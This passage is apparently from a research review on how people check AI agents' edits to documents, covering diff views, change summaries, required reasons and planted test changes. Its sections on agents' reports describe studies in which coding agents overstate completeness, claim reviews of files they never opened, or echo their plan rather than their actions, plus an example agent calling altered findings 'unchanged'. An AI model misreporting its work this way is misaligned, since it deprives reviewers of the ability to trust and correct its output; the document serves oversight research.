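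A reviewer also has to look at the comparison between the old and new text. *TreeWriter* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor for long documents that stores text as a tree of sections and subsections. Before an AI edit takes effect, the program opens a confirmation screen with the original text on the left and a highlighted diff on the right. The user can accept the new text, reject it, or edit it before accepting.

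Twelve students edited a 4,000-word article and wrote a short essay with TreeWriter, and did similar tasks with Google Docs and Gemini. They rated their control over edits to the article at 5.0 out of 7 with TreeWriter and 3.75 with Google Docs. One said the highlighted changes saved time when comparing versions. Another asked to use a separate diff program while working in Google Docs.

Yet many participants said they often accepted TreeWriter's suggestions without looking closely, even though the confirmation screen showed them the comparison and required a click. Zhang and colleagues did not plant any errors, so it's unknown how many bad edits participants accepted. Participants were also under time pressure, and they had less reason to care about each sentence because the article wasn't their own.

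One participant, a student, noticed that the AI's version had changed their point about plagiarism into one about cheating. A side-by-side view can reveal meaning changes like this to an author who reads it.

The two studies support showing the original beside the change because it is convenient and because every other check depends on it. Neither study provides evidence that it makes people more careful.

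### Labels that reassure

Extra information can also make reviewers too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on how people check an agent that looks things up on the web. Their agent doesn't edit documents, but as with document editing, a person must decide whether to accept the result after the agent has finished a long series of small steps.

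In the first study, participants saw the agent's usual record of its steps, with explanations and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Participants noticed the estimate in only three of those attempts. Many found the record long and repetitive.

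The second study compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short explanation with links to evidence, and a list of requirements and assumptions. For the aquarium task, the list might include an assumption that the family doesn't live in Washington state, which affects the price. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the list. The questions differed between designs, so some of the gap may be due to how difficult the questions were.

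People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A comment from an editing agent, such as "tightened for clarity", could have the same effect. It sounds sensible and may even be true, but it doesn't show that the edit also removed a "may".

The final study tested a full interface built from the list. The interface marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong.

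| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when participants correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The apparent gain came entirely from two right answers that they had rejected with the ordinary record. The new interface helped them find errors sooner but not more often, and it made them more confident in answers they should have rejected.

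The study had too few participants to rule out a real improvement or decline. The rise in confidence is uncertain too, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues plausibly suggest that it happened because the green ticks were highly visible and sometimes wrong. The researchers had assigned the ticks according to the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting got a tick.

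Labels such as "wording only" or "meaning preserved" can mislead when they come from the agent that made the edit. If the agent misses that deleting "may have" strengthens a claim, its label will reassure the reviewer about an edit that needs checking. InkSync's labels also come from the model that writes the edits, but they only mark what to check and never mark an edit as safe. That approach seems better, at least until someone shows that the reassuring labels are almost always right.

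### Requiring a decision and a reason

Another approach is to make suggested edits harder to accept. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws: an invented theory with fake references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal. All students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes.

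The researchers randomly assigned 129 students to two groups. One group had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and the other also had to write a brief reason each time.

| | Separate decisions | Separate decisions with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who had to give reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions, and this was true for all four kinds of flaw. They accepted sound suggestions at least as often, so they weren't simply more negative. The drop in accepted flawed suggestions is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop in the share of students who accepted everything could be.

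Requiring a separate decision on each suggestion made almost no difference on its own. In a third group, students could accept all the suggestions at once, and 32% did, almost the same share as among students who had to click eight times to do so. Removing the "accept all" button from a program such as Google Docs would therefore probably not be enough. TreeWriter's confirmation screen supports this conclusion, since its users also had to click before each change.

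Students often gave poor reasons for their decisions. Those who accepted a flawed suggestion wrote things like "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same short phrase. Of the students who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that it might be false. More objected that it didn't fit their argument. That objection led them to the right decision, but it wouldn't protect them from an invented theory that did fit. Tao and colleagues suggest that students also need guidance on what to check.

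For edits, a specific question might work better than an open request for a reason. If an agent has deleted "may have", the program could display "What evidence supports the stronger claim?" An author who knows that follow-up lasted only six weeks would find it hard to answer without noticing the problem. This approach is untested, but it would address the shallow reasons that Tao and colleagues found.

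It's also unclear why writing reasons helped. Writing them takes time, and being asked for them hints that some suggestions are bad, and either could explain the effect. The students judged advice about their proposals before the model had changed any text, so they weren't reading a diff. Half of the suggestions were flawed, and most of the flaws were additions or bad plans, not small changes in wording. The experiment is good evidence that requiring an explanation can make people more selective, but weaker evidence of how many lost hedges they would catch.

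Three of the studies so far report enough to compare how often people accepted something wrong.

| Design | What people judged | Wrong items accepted without it | Wrong items accepted with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and suggested searches, from Laban and colleagues | Edits with false facts | 76.6% | 56.5% |
| Ticks, assumptions and links, from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Answers from a web agent | 45.8% | 45.8% |
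| Written reasons, from Tao and colleagues | Flawed advice on a proposal | 65% | 41% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the designs by these figures. Still, the two designs that reduced acceptance both encouraged people to look up a particular suggestion or explain their choice, while the one that didn't gave them better-organised material to read. Briakou and colleagues' highlights are a partial exception, since they helped without requiring any extra action. But their participants had no document to finish and were only looking for differences, whereas someone approving an agent's edits usually wants to get on with the work.

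### Limiting the number of marks

Requiring a reason for every edit would be impractical in a long document. The students who gave reasons and didn't accept everything took a median of 297 seconds on eight suggestions, or about 37 seconds each. At that rate, 200 edits would take about two hours. Edits of a word or two should go faster, but people would probably start giving meaningless reasons, such as "fine", long before the end.

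None of these experiments varied only the number of marks, so the case for using fewer is indirect and rests partly on what participants said. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study expected to check only some of the requirements because there were too many. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared an ordinary chat with a design that attaches AI comments to particular passages. One user said that getting suggestions a little at a time "felt like I had to actually think" about which changes to apply.

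That study also found a more direct way to reduce the number of marks, by having the agent make fewer edits. When participants wanted a local change, the chat often altered the surrounding text too, while the attached comments kept the edits to the relevant passage. For changes to the whole document, both designs altered similar amounts of text.

If the agent has already made the edits, the program has to choose which ones to emphasise, and marking less text can mean missing more differences. Without a preference for short phrases, Briakou and colleagues' program marked 54% of the words in the English sentences and covered 76% of what people had marked as different. With that preference, it marked 37% of the words and covered 61% of what people had marked. The researchers didn't test both versions on readers, so nobody knows whether the cleaner display would have made up for the differences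 it left unmarked.

A program can reduce that risk by keeping the ordinary diff for every edit and reserving warnings and questions for the edits most likely to change the meaning. In the earlier example of a tool that flags 52 of 200 edits, writing a reason for each flagged edit would take about half an hour at the students' pace. That might be reasonable for a medical report or a contract, but few people would do it for an email.

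## Summaries of changes for long revisions

An agent that edits a 40-page report can make several hundred edits, too many for most people to check one by one. Many reviewers will read a summary of the changes instead. That saves time, but a reviewer who reads only the summary will miss any change in meaning that it leaves out, however carefully they read.

An accurate line in a summary can also hide a change in meaning. "Tightened the results section" is a fair description of deleting "may have" from the sentence about the drug, but it doesn't show that the claim is now more certain.

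### Grouping edits by theme

In *A Tale of Two Revisions* (Santosh, Modani and Saxena, 2024), the aim is a summary that groups edits by theme and links each statement to the edits behind it. The method has four steps:

1. A diff program finds the changed sentences, numbers them, and marks the deleted and inserted words in each.
2. A language model reads every paragraph that contains an edit and describes each numbered edit, including its likely purpose.
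3. The model reads all the descriptions and groups those that share a theme. An edit can belong to several groups.
4. The model describes each group in a line or two, followed by the numbers of its edits, so that the reader can go from the summary to the text.

If the descriptions are too long for the model to read at once, the program splits them into batches. It first turns each description into an embedding, so that it can put similar ones in the same batch.

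The diff in the first step was essential. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 compared two plain texts without it, they missed real edits and invented others, such as reporting a sentence as new when it was the same in both versions.

To test the summaries, the researchers hired seven freelancers to write their own of the changes made to scientific papers after peer review. The researchers kept 45 of the 95 summaries they received. The papers had an average of 75 changed sentences, which the freelancers grouped into an average of 14.5 themes.

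The researchers defined a theme as the edits that stem from one reviewer's comment. This suits papers revised after peer review, but an agent often works from a single instruction. If a user asks it to "tighten this report", all the edits would form one theme, and the summary would be correct but useless. For oversight, it makes more sense to group edits by their effect, such as "hedges removed in six places".

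The freelancers' software also sorted likely spelling and grammar corrections into a group of surface edits, which the freelancers could change. The sorting was based on how many characters differed and whether the words had the same root. A rule like this would probably class the change from "tolerated" to "tolerate" as a grammar correction, even though it widens a claim's scope.

### How the summaries scored

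Santosh and colleagues' measures included coverage, the share of edits that the model linked to at least one theme. They also used the omega index, which measures how closely the model's grouping of the edits matched a person's. It is based on the share of edit pairs that the model and the person put together in the same number of themes, corrected for chance agreement as in kappa.

To compare the wording, they matched each of the freelancer's theme descriptions with the model's most similar one and averaged the embedding similarity across the pairs.

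| Model and method | Coverage | Omega | Similarity of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, two plain texts | Not measured | Not measured | 0.35 |
| GPT-4, diff | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4, diff, edits described first | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4, same, with similar edits batched | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5, diff | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5, diff, edits described first | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.47 |

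GPT-4 linked nearly every edit to a theme, but its groups matched the freelancers' only slightly better than chance. Some of the mismatch must come from differences in taste, since people also disagree about themes. GPT-3.5 got the highest similarity score in the table because it often gave each edit its own theme, which produced close matches but hardly summarised anything.

A summary can have high coverage without telling readers what changed. One of GPT-4's themes counted as covering 19 edits, from the release of some code to "deletion of certain details about pre-training techniques", but a reader would still have to open the edits to find out which details were deleted. In another case, the only change to a sentence was a hyphen added to "crossmodal", but the model summarised the whole sentence as if its content were new.

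These results are old, and current models would probably do much better, but there seem to be no published reports of newer models' scores on the same 45 summaries. In their 2026 survey, Lan and colleagues still list coverage, factual grounding and coherence as problems when models summarise edits to large documents.

### Finding conflicts before the edit

A summary comes after the agent has changed the document. *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents an editor that shows the likely consequences of a change before the document changes. It is designed for lists of requirements and preferences that AI agents consult, such as the design of a game or the facts a chatbot remembers about a user.

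When the user enters a new piece of information, the program searches the existing list for statements that may conflict with it. It uses a knowledge graph, a record of the things mentioned in the list and how they relate, to help find conflicts that become apparent only when several statements are considered together. The program highlights possible conflicts in red or pink, depending on how serious they seem. The user can then ask the AI to suggest a fix for a single statement or to revise the whole list.

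Twelve people used both this editor and ChatGPT's canvas to add information to existing lists. Half of them first asked this editor to flag conflicts without rewriting anything, then resolved the conflicts one at a time, though they could have had the AI revise everything at once. Participants seemed more engaged with this editor than with canvas but didn't report a significantly higher workload. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so this is weak evidence that the extra checking doesn't add to the workload.

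This approach would help most with edits that affect distant text. If someone wants to change the drug report's definition of relapse, a search for conflicts should find the results that depend on it before the agent edits anything. A summary of the finished edits might mention only the definition. The approach would help less when the instruction is "tighten this", because the user hasn't supplied a new fact that could conflict with the document.

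### The history of each sentence

*IRIS* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) organises edits by their place in the text. Its editor shades each passage by how often the writer has revised it, with the darkest shade at four edits. When the writer points at a shaded sentence, a box lists its earlier versions with the deleted and added words.

This would work well for showing drift over several rounds of editing. If an agent changed "may have reduced" to "seems to have reduced" and later to "reduced", both steps would appear in one box. The shading is less useful for finding such a sentence, because it shows how many edits were made, not how they affected the meaning. Removing a hedge in a single edit produces the same pale shade as adding a comma. Moved text also loses its history, since the editor treats cutting and pasting as a deletion and an insertion.

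Writers can also filter the history with a phrase such as "tone" or "wording changes", and a language model tags the matching versions. If they ask questions about the history, the answers quote the old and new words and link to the versions they came from, so writers can check each statement.

Fourteen creative writers tried an early version of the editor, and 11 used the revised one for four to seven sessions each. The final texts averaged 1,952 words, but the editor recorded an average of 879 versions per writer, too many to read in order. One participant discovered from the highlighting that "The snack" had become "My snack". Another contrasted the editor with Google Docs, where they had to search through old versions of the whole document to recover one small change.

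Participants in these studies all reviewed their own fiction, and the researchers wanted to know how the tool helped them understand their writing process. Someone checking an agent's edits didn't make them, so they can't rely on memory. The editor also uses keystrokes and pauses to infer whether a writer was planning or revising, and an agent produces neither.

### What coding agents report about their own work

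In a chat, the agent that made the edits usually also writes the summary, so the summary may omit changes in meaning that the agent didn't recognise. If an agent treats deleting "may have" as tightening, it has no reason to report that the claim became stronger.

No published study seems to have measured how often agents misdescribe their edits to prose. The closest measurements come from programming, where agents routinely end a task by reporting what they did.

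*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with automatic logs of the agents' actions in 5,115 coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, but the actions include reading files and running searches, which few people would want in a summary.

Their other finding is more worrying for reviewers. They tested whether a report resembled what the agent had planned or what it had done, after reducing all three records to sequences of actions such as "read" and "write". If R is the report, P the plan and L the log, the measure is

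repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

where LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the same quantity that a diff program computes, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. For example, if a report has four steps, all of which appear in order in the plan but only two in the log, the result is 4/4 − 2/4 = 0.5. A positive value means that the report is closer to the plan.

Across 2,327 sessions the median was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. The way similarity was measured may explain part of this link, since a log that matches the plan badly may match any text badly. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed the result, though. If editing agents behave the same way, an agent that planned to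 "shorten without changing the meaning" and then deleted a caveat might still report that it had only shortened the text.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with the records of the work. One researcher made the comparisons, and a second verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

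Many such claims are about whether software works, which has no close equivalent in prose, but an editing agent could make some of the others. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, about a third overstated how complete the work was. One agent said "all changes are in place" after updating one component, when other controls on the same page still needed the change. An agent asked to replace a term throughout a report could make the same mistake.

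Agents also overstate how much they have read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of test runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. A statement such as "I checked the whole document for consistency" therefore deserves little weight without a record of what the agent opened.

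### Why some studies find few mismatches

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) reports a far lower figure. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes with a description for reviewers. Of 23,247 pull requests written by agents, only 1.7% had a description that clearly didn't match the changes. The rate varied by agent, from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

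The two studies counted different things. Yang and colleagues checked individual claims against a full record of the work. Gong and colleagues used a formula that compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code, and checks whether the types of file and task mentioned in the description fit the changes. In a hand-labelled sample, the formula found 55% of the mismatched descriptions. It would almost never detect a false claim such as "no findings were changed", because that sentence could accompany a diff of any size.

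When people classified 432 descriptions of code changes that were at least partly wrong, the most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming a change that wasn't in the code. Another 22.0% left out significant changes. Readers can discover a false claim by looking for the change in the code, but an incomplete description doesn't tell them what to look for.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used embedding similarity to compare pull request descriptions with the code, and agents' descriptions scored slightly higher than people's (0.94 against 0.93 on one measure). This suggests that the descriptions are usually about the right changes. But Frias's tests showed that a similarity score can stay high when a text reverses the meaning, so it can't establish that the descriptions are accurate.

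### Accounts of changes to prose

The best figures on summaries of prose revisions concern those published by organisations. Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of these policies with any account the company published of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. The eight revisions with such an account contained 392 changes that altered a commitment.

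| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this commitment changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or its general type, but not how it changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

The main danger in thematic summaries is that a line can be true without showing how the meaning changed. If a summary says only that a company has revised its safeguard requirements, the reader still has to find out which ones it loosened. One Google DeepMind threshold gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. In a revision, the company replaced it with a threshold that mentioned only "historical rates", and its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

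The accounts were also less likely to identify a change clearly if it weakened a commitment. They failed to do so for 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Companies have a motive to advertise stronger commitments, although Zhu doesn't infer intent. An agent has no reputation to protect in this way, so its summaries may not show the same imbalance.

Longer accounts weren't much better than short ones. Listing more separate changes seemed to help, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. For one revision, Anthropic published a redline (a full marked-up diff) alongside a changelog and a version history. The redline showed all five of the important changes. The two prose accounts missed one and described another only partly.

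Language models did much of the labelling, and they often disagreed with Zhu's final labels on whether an account described a change fully or only partly. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the split between the first two rows.

*FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from agents that revise company filings. It tests them on 380 reviews based on real correspondence with the US financial regulator. One agent raises concerns about a filing, and another revises it and writes a reply. If a concern calls for a change to the filing, the evaluator looks for that change in the final document and gives no credit for a promise in the reply. The system that met the most requirements still failed to meet 24% of those belonging to concerns its first agent had raised. The researchers didn't count how many replies claimed that unmet requirements had been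 met, so this isn't a rate of false reporting, but it does show how often a reader could be misled by assuming that a concern has been fixed because it got a reply.

### An account computed from the two versions

A program can instead build the summary from the documents, without using the agent's description of its changes. *ACE* (2026), a slide-editing system, evaluates its edits this way. Every slide and object has a permanent identifier, so a program can compare the original with the current version and list what the agent added, removed or modified. An LLM judge then decides whether those edits carry out the instruction.

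Paragraph identifiers would also help with reports. A moved paragraph would keep its identifier, so the program could report a move instead of a deletion and an unrelated insertion. This works only if the agent edits the existing paragraphs. If it writes out the whole document again, the program has to match paragraphs by their content.

Suppose a user asks an agent to tighten the drug report without changing its findings. The agent might finish with this account: "I tightened the results, moved the length of the trial to the start of the sentence, and put the recruitment sentence in the active voice. The findings are unchanged." An account computed from the two versions could look like this:

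| Section | Old wording | New wording | Effect, according to an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | the drug may have reduced relapse | the drug reduced relapse | More certain |
| Results | although follow-up lasted only six weeks | six-week | Length kept, but no longer a limitation |
| Methods | Participants were recruited from three clinics | Three clinics recruited the participants | Mostly wording, but now names the clinics as the recruiters |

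The agent's summary is accurate except for its last sentence, the one a busy reviewer most wants to believe. Nothing in the summary would lead the reviewer to notice that "may have" is missing.

The computed account can also contain errors, because a model wrote the last column and might have labelled the first row "wording only". Even then, a reader could see that the hedge had gone, because a program copied the old and new wording from the documents. This is a good reason for a summary to quote the changed words as well as describe them.

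With 200 edits, the table would be as long as the diff it was meant to replace. The program could group the rows by effect and show a count for each group, such as "hedges removed: 6" or "wording only: 148", and the reader could open a group to see its edits. The program can also check that every edit number appears in at least one group. At GPT-4's coverage of 96%, about eight of the 200 edits would be missing, and the program could list those separately. It can't check whether the model put an edit in the right group, so an edit that removed a hedge could still be listed under "wording only".

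The agent's account is still useful for information the two versions don't contain, above all the reasons for an edit. An agent might have dropped the caveat because the discussion section repeats it, or because the user set a word limit. A reviewer can check whether the discussion section does repeat the caveat, and may disagree that the word limit justified cutting it.

Software can also test some of the claims in the agent's account. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a coding agent's report with the record of its work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers gave the same model the same records and only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%. For the drug report, similar software could show the reviewer "The findings are unchanged" beside the row marked "More certain".

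## A review procedure and how to test it

The steps below combine the parts described so far into one proposed procedure. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

1. The user names the passages that the agent may change, and the editing program blocks any edit outside them.
2. The program compares each new draft with the base version, the last one a person approved, as well as with the previous draft.
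3. Software classifies the edits. Simple rules mark every changed hedge, negation, number and "shall", and an LLM judge compares the old and new claims.
4. The reviewer sees the likely meaning changes first, with the old and new wording together.
5. The reviewer then goes through the other edits in the full diff.
6. The program records both wordings of every edit, the reviewer's decision and, for flagged edits, a short reason.

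The program has to enforce the first step, because an instruction such as "change only the results section" works only if the agent follows it. Limiting the edits can leave a document inconsistent, for example if the agent changes a definition but can't edit the results that depend on it. The agent can then list the other passages it would change and wait for permission.

The second step keeps deletions visible. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that when AI drafts a legal document, a lawyer can find a missing precedent only by redoing the work. But when an agent edits an existing document, the base version still contains whatever the agent deleted. Comparing against the base version also exposes drift over repeated edits. Each approval resets the base version, however, so a document can still drift if approvals are hasty. For a contract, it makes sense to keep the original signed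 version as a second reference.

Until someone approves the edits, other readers should keep seeing the base version. Some Wikipedia editions do this with a system called FlaggedRevs, which hides edits by untrusted users until a reviewer accepts them. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) studied 17 language editions and found strong evidence that the system keeps low-quality edits from the public.

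The evidence for putting likely meaning changes at the top of a review comes from programming. In an experiment in *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed code with defects planted in two files. The odds of finding one defect were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. For example, if 60% of reviewers found it when its file came first, about 35% would find it when the file came last. The position of the other defect made no difference, so order probably matters only for some kinds of error. A diff in document order puts the conclusions near the end, where a tired reviewer is most likely to skim them.

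### An example with 200 edits

Suppose an agent makes 200 edits to a report and 10 of them change the meaning. A reviewer without a tool catches 4 of those 10, or 40%. The rates in this example are invented.

A tool then flags 80% of the real changes and 10% of the 190 harmless edits, or 8 + 19 = 27 edits. The reviewer checks flagged edits more closely and the rest less closely.

| | Meaning changes | Share the reviewer catches | Number found |
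|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 10 | 40% | 4.0 |
| With the tool, flagged | 8 | 70% | 5.6 |
| With the tool, not flagged | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |

With the tool, the reviewer finds 6 changes instead of 4. But the reviewer's chance of catching each of the two changes the tool missed falls from 40% to 20%. If both are dropped caveats, the reviewer has become worse at finding dropped caveats, even though the reviewer finds more changes overall.

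The total can go down too. Let s be the share of real changes that the tool flags, and keep everything else the same. Then:

number found = 10 × (0.7s + 0.2(1 − s)) = 2 + 5s

The reviewer finds as many changes with the tool as without it when the tool flags 40% of them (s = 0.4). If it flags only a quarter, the reviewer finds 3.25, fewer than without it. That rate is plausible because the best method for finding missing facts in medical notes caught 24.6% of the incomplete notes.

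The harm comes entirely from reviewers being less attentive to unflagged edits. A reviewer who still caught 40% of those would never do worse with the tool than without it.

### Whether flags draw attention away

People seem to search unmarked material less well. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) reviews earlier experiments on spell-checkers and breast X-rays. In both, skilled readers were more likely to miss a target when the software had left it unmarked than when they worked without the software.

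Wrong advice can be worse than no advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified samples of dark and light cells. On samples where a simulated AI gave the wrong answer, people who saw its advice erred 35% of the time, compared with 4% for people who worked alone. Telling people about the risk of error lowered their error rate only to 32%. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports a better result: people who knew a tool's drawbacks relied on it less and kept its benefits. A warning takes little effort to include, but it would be unwise to depend on it.

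Another remedy is to hide the flags until the reviewer has made a first judgement. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested this with 20 students searching breast X-rays, a tenth of which contained a cancer. The students missed 29% of cancers when the software's marks appeared at once and 21% when the marks appeared after a first look. The improvement came from images where the mark was in the wrong place. When the mark was right, students missed slightly more cancers with the delay (11% instead of 6%), and when there was no mark, the delay made no clear difference.

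An unflagged meaning change is most like the images with no mark, so Kunar's result is not a strong reason to hide flags in a long revision. For a one-page document, an unaided first reading takes little time and may help. The flags should appear automatically after that, because when a companion experiment let students choose whether to see the marks, they chose to see them only 34% of the time.

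### Why people miss rare changes

In the example, only 5% of the edits change the meaning, and people often miss rare things. Kunar cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them from other items about as well as when they were common, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished, so the average effect is probably somewhat too high.

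These experiments used pictures, whereas in a diff the program has already located every edit. Still, a reviewer who has just accepted 60 harmless edits has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and may accept a borderline change, such as "suggest" to "indicate", without much thought.

In the example, 10 of the 200 edits (5%) are real meaning changes. The share is 30% among flagged edits (8 of 27) and about 1% among unflagged edits (2 of 173). If readers miss rare changes more often, as people miss rare targets in visual search, flagging makes the flagged list easier to review well and the rest of the diff harder.

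Adding reviewers doesn't automatically help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed students' judgements of blood cell images. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed 51.1% of those, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more. If each person is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability

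p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is less than p whenever p is below a half. For a reviewer who catches 40% of meaning changes, the majority of three would catch about 35%. It is better to let a single objection hold up an edit. Two reviewers who each catch 40% would then catch up to 64% between them, though the real figure would be lower because people tend to miss the same things.

### Planted targets in other inspection work

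Airports deal with rare targets by adding fake ones. A system called threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags, then immediately notifies the screener that the threat was fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require this system. In the study, screeners at a European airport caught 88% of the fake threats. At many airports, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

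Planted targets may also improve detection of real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters and received extra trials that always contained a target and were followed by feedback. In one experiment, detection of real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no clear increase in false alarms. But when students searched for two letters and the planted trials contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. A review team that plants only deleted hedges should therefore not expect to get better at noticing dropped caveats.

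Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result. They planted targets, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, told participants about them, and compared this with having two people read every image. In their more realistic experiment, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and were no better at telling images with a target from those without. Planted changes are therefore a well-established way to measure reviewers' performance and may also improve it, but that is not yet established.

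### Choosing planted changes and keeping them out of the document

Riz à Porta and colleagues also asked screeners to rate 600 of the airport's fake threats. The screeners judged that 34% looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Changing "may have reduced" to "definitely cured" would be similarly unrealistic in a document. The best planted changes are ones that agents have really made, taken from the record of past decisions and adapted to the new document. They should cover all eight kinds of change described earlier, and two people should agree beforehand that each one alters the meaning.

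The test also needs planted harmless edits, such as the clinic sentence, to measure false alarms. The agent's own edits can't serve this purpose unless someone has checked them first.

Two or three planted changes per document are probably enough. Adding 10 to the example would double the number of meaning changes, which might make the reviewer more alert than in ordinary work. Reviewers should know that the team plants changes, but not where or when.

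A planted change that reached a published medical report would be worse than the problem it was meant to measure. The following precautions should prevent this:

- The program plants changes only in a separate review copy, and only in sentences that the agent did not edit.
- It keeps a list of every planted change with its location and original wording.
- When the review ends, it shows the reviewer the planted changes and builds the final document from the base version and the approved real edits. It never builds the final document from the review copy.
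- Before release, it compares the final document with the base version and blocks publication if any difference lacks an approved edit.

If the reviewer has rewritten a sentence that contains a planted change, a person has to transfer the rewrite by hand.

### Computing the rates

The detection rate is the share of planted meaning changes that the reviewer objected to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless planted edits that the reviewer objected to. An objection counts only if it identifies the changed wording, because reviewers can object for reasons unrelated to the change. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026), reviewers made 132 judgements of altered financial documents and called 15 of them suspicious, but in three of those cases their reasons applied equally to the genuine documents.

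A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a reviewer catches a share p of n planted changes, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives a 95% range for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Result | Measured rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Caught 8 of 20 planted changes | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| Caught 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| Caught 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
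| Caught 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| Objected to 3 of 60 harmless edits | 5% | 2% to 14% |

A reviewer who catches all ten planted changes might still miss a quarter of such changes in the long run. Distinguishing a procedure that catches 40% of changes from one that catches 60% takes about 100 planted changes under each, with documents randomly assigned to the two procedures. At three changes per document, that requires about 70 documents in total. The uncertainty is greater if a few reviewers supply most of the data, because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

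The two rates belong together, since a reviewer can raise the first simply by objecting to more edits. Psychologists separate skill from suspicion with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer with a 40% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 1.39, and one with rates of 60% and 13% has a d′ of 1.38. The second reviewer catches 50% more changes but is no better at telling them from harmless edits. The extra false alarms may still be acceptable for a contract, where a missed change does more harm than a needless question.

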